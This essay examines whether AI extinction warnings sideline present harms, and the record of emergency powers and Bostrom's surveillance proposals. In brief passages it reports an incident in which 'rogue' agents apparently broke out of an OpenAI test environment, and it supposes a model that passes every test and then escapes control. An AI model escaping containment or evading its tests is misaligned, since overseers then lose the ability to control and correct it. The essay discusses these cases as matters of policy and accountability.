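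The funding gap between the two camps is huge, but that doesn't mean one took money from the other. A donor who gives to AI safety might otherwise have paid for pandemic research or malaria nets, or kept the money. Bareis and colleagues claim that spending on one future inevitably takes from something else. That may be true in this broad sense, but what loses out need not be work on another AI problem.

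Government spending is a better place to look, because a ministry often has a fixed budget for AI. To show that Britain's AI Security Institute diverted money from people harmed by algorithms, a critic would need evidence that the same ministry cut or refused funding for them, preferably including a memo that gives the reason. The size of the institute's budget alone doesn't show that money was diverted.

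O'Sullivan also argues that extinction warnings draw researchers away from present harms. Universities set up centres for AI safety, and young researchers who see money and prestige there build their careers around superintelligence. This could leave fewer people to study workplace surveillance, even if no funder cut its budget for that work. The argument is plausible because there are only so many good doctoral students in computer science. But some of those who chose superintelligence might otherwise have joined an AI company or a bank, and O'Sullivan doesn't say how many would have studied present harms.

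### The scope of laws

Laws about extinction risk can miss present harms because of how they decide which systems to cover. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that President Biden's 2023 order applied its reporting requirements only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Software that wrongly stops a disability benefit needs only a tiny fraction of that computation, so its makers had nothing to report under this rule, however many people it hurt.

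A threshold like this is a reasonable way to find the most powerful models, and it does not harm people claiming benefits if another law protects them. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending its provisions on bias as well as its reporting duties, and he did not do so to prioritise extinction risk.

Bareis and colleagues argue that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped make existential risk central to American policy. This is hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's refusal to act on calls for restrictions. Loi and colleagues attribute quite different views to the same two investors. They cite Thiel's warning that world government could constrain innovation, and Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

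American state legislators seem to have paid very little attention to rogue AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state committees on AI with research in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. None of the committee reports addressed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones, though 48% of the research papers did. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. Counting topics is a rough way to measure attention, a limitation noted in the study, and a committee report is not a law. But these findings do not fit O'Sullivan's claim that political energy gathers around speculative systems. The committees also gave little sustained attention to some less dramatic risks, such as the cultural devaluation of human effort, so legislators can evidently neglect a harm even when they are not focused on extinction.

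In 2024 California's legislature passed bills on both present harms and catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected partly that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems, which is close to what critics of putting extinction risk first say.

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from firing workers solely because an automated system decided it. Those two decisions alone could make a good case that extinction warnings sideline present harms. But Newsom's stated objection was that the workplace bill was too broad and would burden businesses using harmless tools, and by 2026 California had passed laws protecting workers as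 well as laws on frontier models.

**The European delay**

The European Union's AI Act looks like a better example for the critics, because the EU postponed protections for people such as job applicants while the rules for the most powerful models went ahead. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or a welfare benefit. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include extra duties for the models that might cause the most serious harm.

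The reasons given for the delay were unrelated to extinction. When the Commission proposed it in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and that some member states had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. Large European companies had already asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models, citing the cost and complexity of the rules and Europe's ability to compete.

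Legislators set the date for the rules on general-purpose models in the original Act in 2024, and did not bring it forward in 2026. Some of those rules also deal with present harms. For instance, developers have to publish a summary of their training data, which provides part of the disclosure DAIR asked for in 2023. The law that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent.

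Official reasons can be incomplete. The code of practice that helps developers follow the general-purpose rules came out in July 2025, only about two months late, while the standards for high-risk systems fell much further behind. Perhaps officials worked harder on the code because they cared more about powerful models. As Bareis and colleagues note, Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. But different bodies wrote the code and the standards, and the standards had to cover everything from medical devices to recruitment software. To blame extinction warnings for the delay, a critic would need evidence that the warnings affected how officials divided their time. Without that evidence, the European case shows that governments may put off protections against present harms, and that business pressure and slow paperwork may be enough to explain the delay.

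### Whose expertise counts

The critics' hardest argument to answer is that extinction warnings change who gets listened to. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that treating AI as an unprecedented threat requiring specialist knowledge gives industry insiders authority at the expense of democratic debate. Decisions about electricity or working conditions then start to look like engineering problems. O'Sullivan replies that citizens can judge whether the police should use software to predict crime without understanding how programmers train a neural network.

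Bareis and colleagues describe one way extinction warnings can draw effort away from present harms. Many of the papers they reviewed calculate the probability of catastrophe or when a dangerous system will arrive. One suggests that a particular kind of AI system could help reduce the chance of existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Such figures sound objective, and Bareis and colleagues argue that they turn authors into "experts" and imply a duty to act. A woman describing how she was harmed when her benefit stopped has no comparable figure to give her account the same authority.

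Their review suggests that the academic literature on AI and extinction is narrow. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and kept 81 after discarding duplicates and papers not mainly about the subject. Most authors were computer scientists or engineers. Almost none of the papers discussed the political and material conditions on which AI depends, such as who owns the data centres or who can get the chips.

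Because the study selected papers about existential risk, it can't show that those papers displaced research on discrimination. That would require following both kinds of research over several years. The study also acknowledges that critical writers seem to publish elsewhere. The selected papers rarely mention workers or ownership, which is more worrying if ministers rely on them for advice about AI.

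Swoboda and colleagues answer that technology executives were only some of the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that the statement was company propaganda, but it doesn't address the complaint about who is heard. A professor with no shares in OpenAI may know as little as its chief executive about living under an automated benefits system.

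Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is the critics' best example. Three of its four round-table discussions on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality together. More than a hundred organisations, including trade unions and human-rights groups, protested in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

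Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's emphasis by comparing it to climate conferences, which focus on global warming and leave problems such as habitat loss to others. It makes sense for an international meeting to discuss dangers that no country can handle alone, but some present harms also cross borders. Moderators in poorer countries filter material for American companies, and governments use automated systems to judge people arriving from abroad. The summit therefore had good reasons to invite the people affected by these harms.

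Loi and colleagues trace the influence of people worried about extinction through congressional staff. In 2022, a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading a series of "Insight Forums" on AI policy. The placement shows that people worried about extinction had access to an important office, but it doesn't show what they did with that access. Present harms were still on the agenda. One of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections and privacy.

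Expertise also affects how people describe an accident. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that calling the agents "rogue" made the Hugging Face break-in look like a quirk of the technology rather than a security failure by OpenAI. An investigator who starts with rogue agents will ask what goal the agents were pursuing and will probably call an AI researcher, while one who starts with a badly sealed test environment will ask who approved it, which is a question for a lawyer. Both questions are worth asking, since the agents' behaviour could be alarming and OpenAI could still be responsible for letting them out.

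The lists of witnesses, advisers and consultation responses that governments often publish would be better evidence than a poll, which can't settle the question because people may care deeply about benefit claimants while a committee never calls one as a witness. Suppose the share of union representatives and claimants on these lists fell after 2023 for committees that took up extinction risk, but not for similar committees that didn't. This would be a strong sign of sidelining, especially if the committees gave the urgency of extinction as their reason for leaving those people out.

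### Measures that serve both aims

Many people who fear extinction reply that governments needn't choose between preventing it and reducing present harms, because the same measures can help with both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and recommends a coordinated approach to avoid inefficient specialisation.

Incident reporting is a good example. A law could require companies and public bodies to tell a regulator when an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its limits. The regulator would look for patterns, warn others who use the same system and order repairs. It would ask much the same questions about a benefits algorithm that failed after an update as about an agent that broke out of a test, including when the developer noticed, whom it told and whether it had happened before. A regulator with years of practice chasing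 late reports about ordinary software would be better prepared for a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

Audits for extinction risk and audits for present harms overlap less. Inspectors need the same legal powers for both, to demand documents, examine a model and protect employees who speak up. But testing whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen does not show whether it marks down women's job applications. The two tests need different specialists, and an inspectorate that can afford only one must choose between them.

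Present harms may also make extinction more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could magnify other existential risks. Loi and colleagues suggest one way this might happen: human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies cooperate less well, and governments that can't cooperate can't deal with threats to everyone. They think this is about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as an AI with the wrong goals, and complain that longtermists give it far less attention. Neither paper quantifies this connection, but even someone who cares only about survival would have a reason to fund some work on present harms.

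The argument that fair treatment lowers extinction risk is useful for winning allies, but it is a poor foundation for anyone's rights. A ministry owes a hearing to a woman whose benefit has been stopped, whether or not fair treatment affects extinction risk. If it helps her because of that link, it can drop her case when a new study finds no such effect.

The details of a shared measure can also make it one-sided. A register that accepts only incidents with at least fifty deaths would exclude her complaint, even if its founders had promised to cover every kind of harm. Legislators could avoid this by setting a much lower threshold for reports, letting the people affected file them as well as the companies, and reserving some staff for individual complaints. These changes would not stop the regulator from investigating an escaped agent, but they would cost money, some of which might otherwise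 have gone to extinction risk.

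## What happens to emergency powers after they are granted

The suspension charge depends on what governments do with exceptional powers once they have them. According to the critics' third premise, governments tend to abuse these powers and keep them too long, and people with little influence tend to suffer for it. Turkey did all of this after a failed coup in July 2016. The government declared a three-month state of emergency and used it to replace 94 elected mayors in mainly Kurdish provinces, although, as African Arguments' *Coronavirus* points out, the coup had little to do with the Kurds. It renewed the emergency seven times. When the emergency ended in July 2018, parliament quickly passed a law that kept several of the powers for another three years.

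Three separate things went wrong, though critics often treat them as one failure. Replacing the mayors was *misuse* of a power during the emergency. Extending the emergency from three months to two years was *renewal*. The law of July 2018 was *absorption*, in which a legislature moves an emergency power into ordinary law so that officials can use it without declaring an emergency. A time limit can prevent renewal, but it can't protect a mayor who loses her job in the second month or stop parliament from writing the same power into ordinary law.

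### The stomp reflex

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), named the "stomp reflex" in a BBC article in April 2021. CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) summarises his view that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis and were doing so again during the pandemic. According to CSER, Kemp spoke on Australian radio that August about the worry that strict Covid-19 rules might quickly become the norm.

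Cremer and Kemp later described the stomp reflex as governments using emergency powers "to reassert and veil systems of authority". They think emergency powers rest on officials' mistaken belief that the public will panic. Research on disasters suggests that mass panic is a myth and that the people in charge are more likely to panic or to exploit the crisis.

The critics' evidence is of uneven quality. They cite the fall of the Roman Republic and of Weimar Germany, where emergency rule ended in dictatorship, but such disasters are easy to find, and few historians write about emergencies that ended quietly. They also point out that governments used emergency clauses more in 2020 than ever before, but this reflects how widespread the pandemic was and is weak evidence of abuse. Their other main evidence is the Patriot Act and a statistical study of natural disasters. The disaster study matters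 most for the general claim because it covers countries where nothing dramatic happened.

### Deaths and rights after natural disasters

In *Emergencies*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) asked whether constitutions that give governments more emergency powers save more lives in disasters. They examined up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, counting only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. This gave them up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in one year.

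They scored each constitution on six features. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must agree, and what grounds are required. The other three concern the powers the government gains, which may include dissolving parliament, suspending rights, and seizing property or censoring the media. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people the disaster affected, the previous year's deaths, and differences in income, population, region and type of government.

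More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers. Of the three kinds of power, the ability to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall, though earthquakes and floods killed more people where emergencies were easy to declare.

In their abstract, Bjørnskov and Voigt blame rights violations on constitutions that make it easy to declare an emergency. But their detailed results also link violations to the powers themselves. After serious disasters, governments with more emergency powers violated people's physical safety more, for instance through torture or political killings. Autocracies restricted speech, movement and political participation more than parliamentary democracies did.

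Bjørnskov and Voigt measured the emergency powers a constitution allowed, so Cremer and Kemp are mistaken when they summarise the study as showing that deaths rise with the number of emergency provisions a government *uses*. The results were much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If using these powers caused deaths, deaths should be higher when governments activate them. The estimates for declared emergencies were imprecise, so such an effect may exist, but the study doesn't demonstrate it.

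Bjørnskov and Voigt think their results are evidence of cause and effect, because governments don't choose when earthquakes strike and disaster-prone countries don't write more generous emergency clauses. But governments do choose their constitutions, and politicians who write themselves sweeping powers may also appoint corrupt building inspectors, which could explain the deaths. The statistical controls remove only some differences of this kind. Bjørnskov and Voigt call the result unexpected and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Rafael Trujillo did this in the Dominican Republic in 1930, when he declared martial law after a hurricane and began a dictatorship that lasted three decades.

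The study is therefore weak evidence that emergency powers kill people, but quite good evidence against assuming that they save lives. Its findings may not apply to every AI measure, since censoring newspapers won't stop a flood, but an order to switch off a data centre might stop a dangerous training run.

### How often governments break their own rules

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) looked for misuse more directly. It counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it illegally, broke the constitution while it lasted, or kept it going past the constitutional time limit. Of 853 declarations, 115 (about 13%) were unlawful.

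That is a lot of lawbreaking, but it is far from the normal outcome. Autocratic governments were more likely to break the rules, as were governments responding to political turmoil rather than natural disasters. An AI emergency would be hard to classify, because an escaped system resembles a natural disaster, while a fight over closing a profitable industry is ordinary political turmoil.

The 13% figure leaves out harm that the constitution permits. It can be lawful for a president to renew an emergency every year for decades, and if a constitution lets a president jail anyone, doing so does not violate it. Still, written limits do seem to have some effect. An earlier study, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018), found signs that constitutional limits constrain even governments that came to power in a military coup.

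**The Covid-19 comparison**

The pandemic let researchers compare many governments facing the same danger at the same time. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared states of emergency. Serbia, Thailand and Mauritius suspended sittings of their legislatures, while Bangladesh and Nigeria suspended court operations.

The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates countries' democracy, checked the pandemic measures of 144 countries against international norms, such as the rule that restrictions must have a time limit and must not discriminate. Its 2021 report found major violations in nine democracies, moderate violations in 23, and major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. Most democracies avoided serious violations, but 32 is too many to be isolated cases. Researchers on the project also found no evidence that violating democratic standards improved public health.

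In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful pandemic emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that better rule of law went with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. This seems to contradict their earlier work, which found that autocracies were the worse offenders.

Both findings can be true because V-Dem judged governments by international norms, while Bjørnskov and Voigt judged them by their own constitutions. An autocrat whose constitution allows almost anything can violate every international norm without acting unconstitutionally, whereas a democracy with strict rules has more ways to break them and probably more judges willing to rule that it has. This doesn't excuse the democracies, because even in an emergency that most people agreed was real, their officials broke rules that citizens were relying on.

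### The National Emergencies Act

American presidents have left the clearest record of renewing emergency powers. In 1973, according to Little at History.com, a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, and another was Harry Truman's Korean War emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which was supposed to keep emergencies from lingering.

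Under the National Emergencies Act, the president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. To use emergency powers, the president must name the laws that grant them. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can end it sooner, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The act doesn't define an emergency, and the powers themselves are in other statutes. One of these lets the president waive rules on dumping garbage at sea.

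The yearly renewal deadline has been better at keeping emergencies from being forgotten than at keeping them short. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* found 48 in force in early 2026, and Reason's *The Government Shutdown Isn't Stopping Trump From Amassing 'Emergency' Powers* (2025) reported roughly 50 in mid-2025. The oldest, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency was still in force in June 2026. By then, twelve national emergencies were more than twenty years old.

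Renewal has become a clerical task, and officials sometimes get it wrong. The Brennan Center notes that another emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president published the renewal notice in March, after the emergency had expired.

Most of the surviving emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions, such as freezing the property of a foreign government or a suspected terrorist. Some of these sanctions may well be justified, and a long emergency isn't always an abuse. But Lazar's argument for time limits still applies, because Congress has had up to 47 years to write ordinary laws instead. The sanctions mainly harm foreigners, who can't vote for an American president who would end them. Some of them also have no influence over the government that the United States wants to punish.

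People can also cite an old emergency to justify a new one. In September 2018, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign interference in American elections, and in September 2026 he continued it for another year (Federal Register, 2026). The Fulcrum reports that Peter Ticktin, who wanted Trump to declare an emergency over the 2026 midterm elections, had cited the 2018 order as a precedent. That order allowed sanctions on foreigners who interfered, so it is a poor precedent for giving a president power over how Americans vote.

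**The border wall**

Congress is supposed to prevent misuse, but its check is weaker than it was meant to be. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 allowed Congress to end an emergency by a vote that the president couldn't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that votes of this kind were unconstitutional. Since 1985 Congress has had to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency the president wants to keep.

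In February 2019, after Congress had repeatedly refused him the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, Trump declared an emergency to get it another way. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) quotes his explanation: "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress couldn't override the veto.

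Trump himself said that ordinary lawmaking would only have been slower. He then took $3.6 billion from military construction projects, including some that would have built schools for soldiers' children. The emergency ended because voters replaced him with President Biden, who revoked it on his first day in office in January 2021, after the courts and Congress had failed to end it. Trump declared it again on his first day back in January 2025.

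### The Patriot Act

The Patriot Act, the usual example of emergency powers that never went away, has a more mixed history. Congress passed it in October 2001 in an atmosphere of emergency, but it was an ordinary statute. Strictly speaking, its powers were therefore not emergency powers, which depend on a declaration. Most of the act had no end date, but Congress set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005.

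| Power | End date set in 2001 | What Congress did later |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen surveillance provisions, such as sharing wiretap results with intelligence agencies | End of 2005 | Made them permanent in March 2006 |
| "Roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another | End of 2005 | Renewed the power several times, then let it lapse in March 2020 |
| Orders for business records, under section 215 | End of 2005 | Renewed the power several times, banned bulk collection in 2015, then let it lapse in March 2020 |
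| Searches that the police reveal only afterwards | None | Left the power in place |

Within five years Congress had made fourteen of the sixteen temporary provisions permanent. The other two lasted more than eighteen years, and even after they lapsed, investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before then.

The two that kept their deadlines fared differently because Congress had to keep debating them. The National Security Agency had been using section 215 to collect most Americans' phone records, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised this. The power was due to expire that June, so members of Congress who wanted to save it had to accept a ban on bulk collection. The sunset clause gave reformers a chance to narrow the power, although it didn't end it in 2015.

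Whether an emergency power becomes part of ordinary policing can matter more than whether it is renewed. Supporters of the Patriot Act, for example, presented it as a response to terrorism, but police can use its secret search power in any federal criminal case. In 2013, federal courts reported more than 11,000 requests for such searches or for further delays in revealing them. Fewer than 1% concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs.

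Cremer and Kemp also trace PRISM, another programme that Snowden exposed, to the Patriot Act. But PRISM, which collected messages from American internet companies, rested mainly on a 2008 law whose surveillance powers Congress has renewed several times. This correction helps their argument more than it hurts it, because by 2008 seven years of temporary measures had made surveillance laws so normal that nobody needed a new attack to justify another.

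The harm was very unequal. Nearly everyone with a phone lost some privacy, though few knew it at the time, and in 2014 a federal oversight board could not identify a case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Immigrants, mostly from Arab and South Asian countries, suffered far more. The government detained 762 of them in its investigation of the September 11 attacks, many for months. It held them under immigration law that predated the Patriot Act, so critics are wrong to blame the act for these detentions, and repealing it would not have freed the detainees.

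### Powers that ended on time or in court

Emergency powers often end. President Obama's swine flu emergency of October 2009 lapsed after a year because he did not renew it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President Bush suspended a law that guaranteed construction workers on federal projects the usual local wage. Low-paid workers rebuilding the Gulf Coast bore the cost, but members of both parties objected and he restored the law within two months. Congress ended the national emergency over Covid-19 in April 2023 with a one-sentence law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. That was three years after Trump declared the emergency and only about a month before Biden planned to end it himself.

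England's lockdown is a harder test because its restrictions were so severe. They reversed the usual rule that people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, reportedly called this approach "Napoleonic" (Prospect, *Taking liberties*). In an interview with Bristol Ideas (2022), the barrister Adam Wagner is quoted as saying that Britain had come as close to a police state as at any time in living memory. In the first months, the police fined people from ethnic minorities at about 1.6 times the rate for white people.

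The last legal Covid restrictions in England ended in February 2022, and most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired the next month, two years after parliament passed it. The lasting changes were mild. Parliament made permanent some rules that let people take part in court hearings by video. The older public health law that ministers had used to order the lockdown also stayed in force, so a future government could use it to order another.

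Courts can act quickly when a president exceeds his powers. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and the owners got their mills back. But the Korean War emergency remained in force into the 1970s and was one of the four that the Senate committee found.

Something similar happened with Trump's tariffs. In April 2025 he declared an emergency over the trade deficit and imposed tariffs on imports from most of the world. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency law he had used didn't allow tariffs, and he ended them the same day. American importers and their customers had been paying them for most of a year. In March, according to the Brennan Center, he renewed the emergency. The ruling had left the declaration in place, so he could still use it to invoke other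 powers.

### Who pays, and for how long

Governments and police often turn new powers on groups that are already mistreated, according to African Arguments, which reports that police officers allegedly shot and killed a 13-year-old boy during a curfew in Nairobi in 2020. The Kurdish mayors, the detained immigrants and the Gulf Coast builders all fit this pattern. The tariffs and the collection of phone records don't, because they affected almost everyone. The premise is therefore right about many of the worst harms, but not about every harm.

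Who bears the burden of an emergency power may also help explain how long it lasts. Lockdowns burdened whole populations, including ministers' own voters, and most governments lifted them within about two years, whereas some sanctions, which burden foreigners, have lasted for decades. A few cases can't prove that this is the reason, and lockdowns also ended because vaccines arrived. But the pattern is plausible, and if it holds, the AI powers to watch are those that burden people with little political influence. If a government used an emergency to halt training at a few rich companies, the companies would sue immediately. If it used the same emergency to search foreign students' laptops, far fewer influential people would object, and the searches might continue long after the companies had resumed training.

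## Emergency measures proposed to protect humanity as a whole

Emergency powers have nearly always been limited to the country that declared them. A Turkish journalist could flee to Germany in 2016, and in 2020 English voters could look at Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, and ask whether theirs was necessary. Measures to protect humanity as a whole might leave people with no other country to flee to or compare with their own, because if one unsupervised laboratory could kill everyone, the rules would have to apply in every country at once.

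Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known account of what those rules might involve. It is more conditional than critics suggest when they cite it as a warning of where the fear of extinction can lead. The surveillance they quote from it is mostly a response to dangers other than a race to build dangerous AI.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

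In his main example, Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In this scenario, the government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out why. It could ban glass, but broken panes would lie around for years. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, bombers destroy many cities and the police enforce the ban with informers, raids and executions on the spot.

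Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the present one, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so caused them great harm.

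Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. The term therefore includes disasters short of extinction. He chose this threshold because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

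He sorts the dangers into four kinds. The last column of the table gives a possible AI version of each.

| Bostrom's name | The danger | What might prevent it | An AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Watching people closely enough to stop them | A program that runs on a laptop and designs a pandemic virus |
| "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors gain by using a devastating technology, or by taking risks with it | Strong global governance | Developers race to build superintelligence and skip safety work |
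| "Worse global warming" | Very many people each do slight damage that adds up | Rules that every country enforces | Firms and ministries hand over decisions to AI until nobody can take them back |
| "Surprising strangelets" | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden flaw that causes disaster | More caution, if nobody else rushes ahead | A model passes every test and then escapes control |

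Bostrom's own example is the race to superintelligence, in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He doubts that surveillance of ordinary citizens would do much to reduce such dangers. It might even make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their people effectively.

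A surveillance network covering every household would be a poor way to stop a race between a few large companies, but it could matter if a catastrophic system could run on a laptop.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventing crimes before they happen, and governing the world more effectively. He expects little from the first two, which leaves preventive policing and global governance. Stopping nearly all invention is unrealistic, and it would do so much harm that he would count it as an existential catastrophe. Changing motives won't help if a single remaining fanatic could still cause a disaster.

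To show what intensive policing could look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to a computer, where AI checks them for suspicious movements and objects. If it finds any, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI check the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, the whole system would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

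Governments without such a system might instead lock people up in advance, for example anyone with more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he does not recommend it.

Even that ratio would be hard to achieve. In a country of 100 million people, if one person in a million would destroy a city, there would be 100 plotters. If the police caught all of them but also jailed one innocent person in a thousand, they would jail about 100,000 innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. To reduce that to a hundred for every plotter, they could jail only one innocent person in ten thousand.

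Governments normally wait for an emergency before using exceptional powers. Bostrom argues that they might have to build a surveillance network in advance and leave it mostly switched off, because it would take years to build and warning of a black ball might come only days or hours ahead. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and risky even if nobody means to turn the key. He suggests designing the system so that it works only when several independent bodies give permission.

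The danger grows the longer a system like this stays on standby. If a would-be despot had a 1% chance of taking it over each year, the chance over fifty years would be about 40%. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He may be right, since governments act badly in panics. But the careful system would still exist when the panic came, and frightened ministers could remove its safeguards.

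### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He also says that he will discuss "almost nothing" of the potential downsides of surveillance and global governance, because people already know them well, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as blowing up a city. It gives no reason to watch people for tax fraud or blasphemy. For the near future he suggests much milder steps, including background checks in some biology laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

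Bostrom writes that, as far as his vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became strong enough to impose safety on everyone else in a dire emergency. He also considers a world in which one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. He argues that a country that refused to monitor its citizens in that world, because its constitution protected their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, and that other countries would have grounds for complaint. A constitutional right that protects people from their own government would then give foreign governments a reason to put pressure on their country.

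### The danger in the response

Cremer and Kemp think proposals like these have a high *response risk*, meaning the danger created by measures against another danger. Climate scientists already include response risk in their assessments. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly. Cremer and Kemp want people to ask likewise whether surveillance could help create the kind of dystopia that existential risk researchers fear.

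Cremer and Kemp compare Bostrom to Marx, who never intended communism to justify a brutal regime but whose ideas Stalin could still use. They don't accuse Bostrom of wanting a dictatorship, but an autocrat could use his ideas and ignore the caveats. In a box of policy implications, Bostrom's paper states that general protection against inventions that let anyone cause mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Cremer and Kemp point out that *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular version by Bostrom and van der Merwe, also tells readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider fundamental changes.

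*Emergency Framing and States of Exception* is right that a minister could copy the box from Bostrom's paper without the caveats. But it goes too far when it calls extreme surveillance his "preferred solution", and it misreads him on bans. It says he dismisses discontinuing certain technologies as "hardly realistic". He says that about stopping almost all invention, and then supports giving up particularly dangerous research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. A ban on one kind of AI would be compatible with his argument.

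Their objection about who would run the system is stronger. The main creators of dangerous technology are often the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that also control surveillance. The overlap is especially close with AI, because no staff could watch eight billion recordings and the freedom tags would depend on advanced AI. The world would have to entrust its most intimate information to organisations that can build such AI.

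Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to examine such proposals in deliberative assemblies. They think it extremely unlikely that a diverse group would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a glorious future. That seems right for a calm discussion, but it is less reassuring if Bostrom is right about how people would vote after losing several cities. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks, which were much smaller than that. A citizens' assembly would therefore probably do more good before a disaster than just after one.

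### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

The closest thing to a historical test of such measures is the response to the atomic bomb, which Cremer and Kemp think harmed democracy. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to give its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead". The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls this arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that it violates constitutional rights and the social contract. Secrecy also grew to an unprecedented level, which weakened public control over the armed forces without clearly preventing the spread of the bomb.

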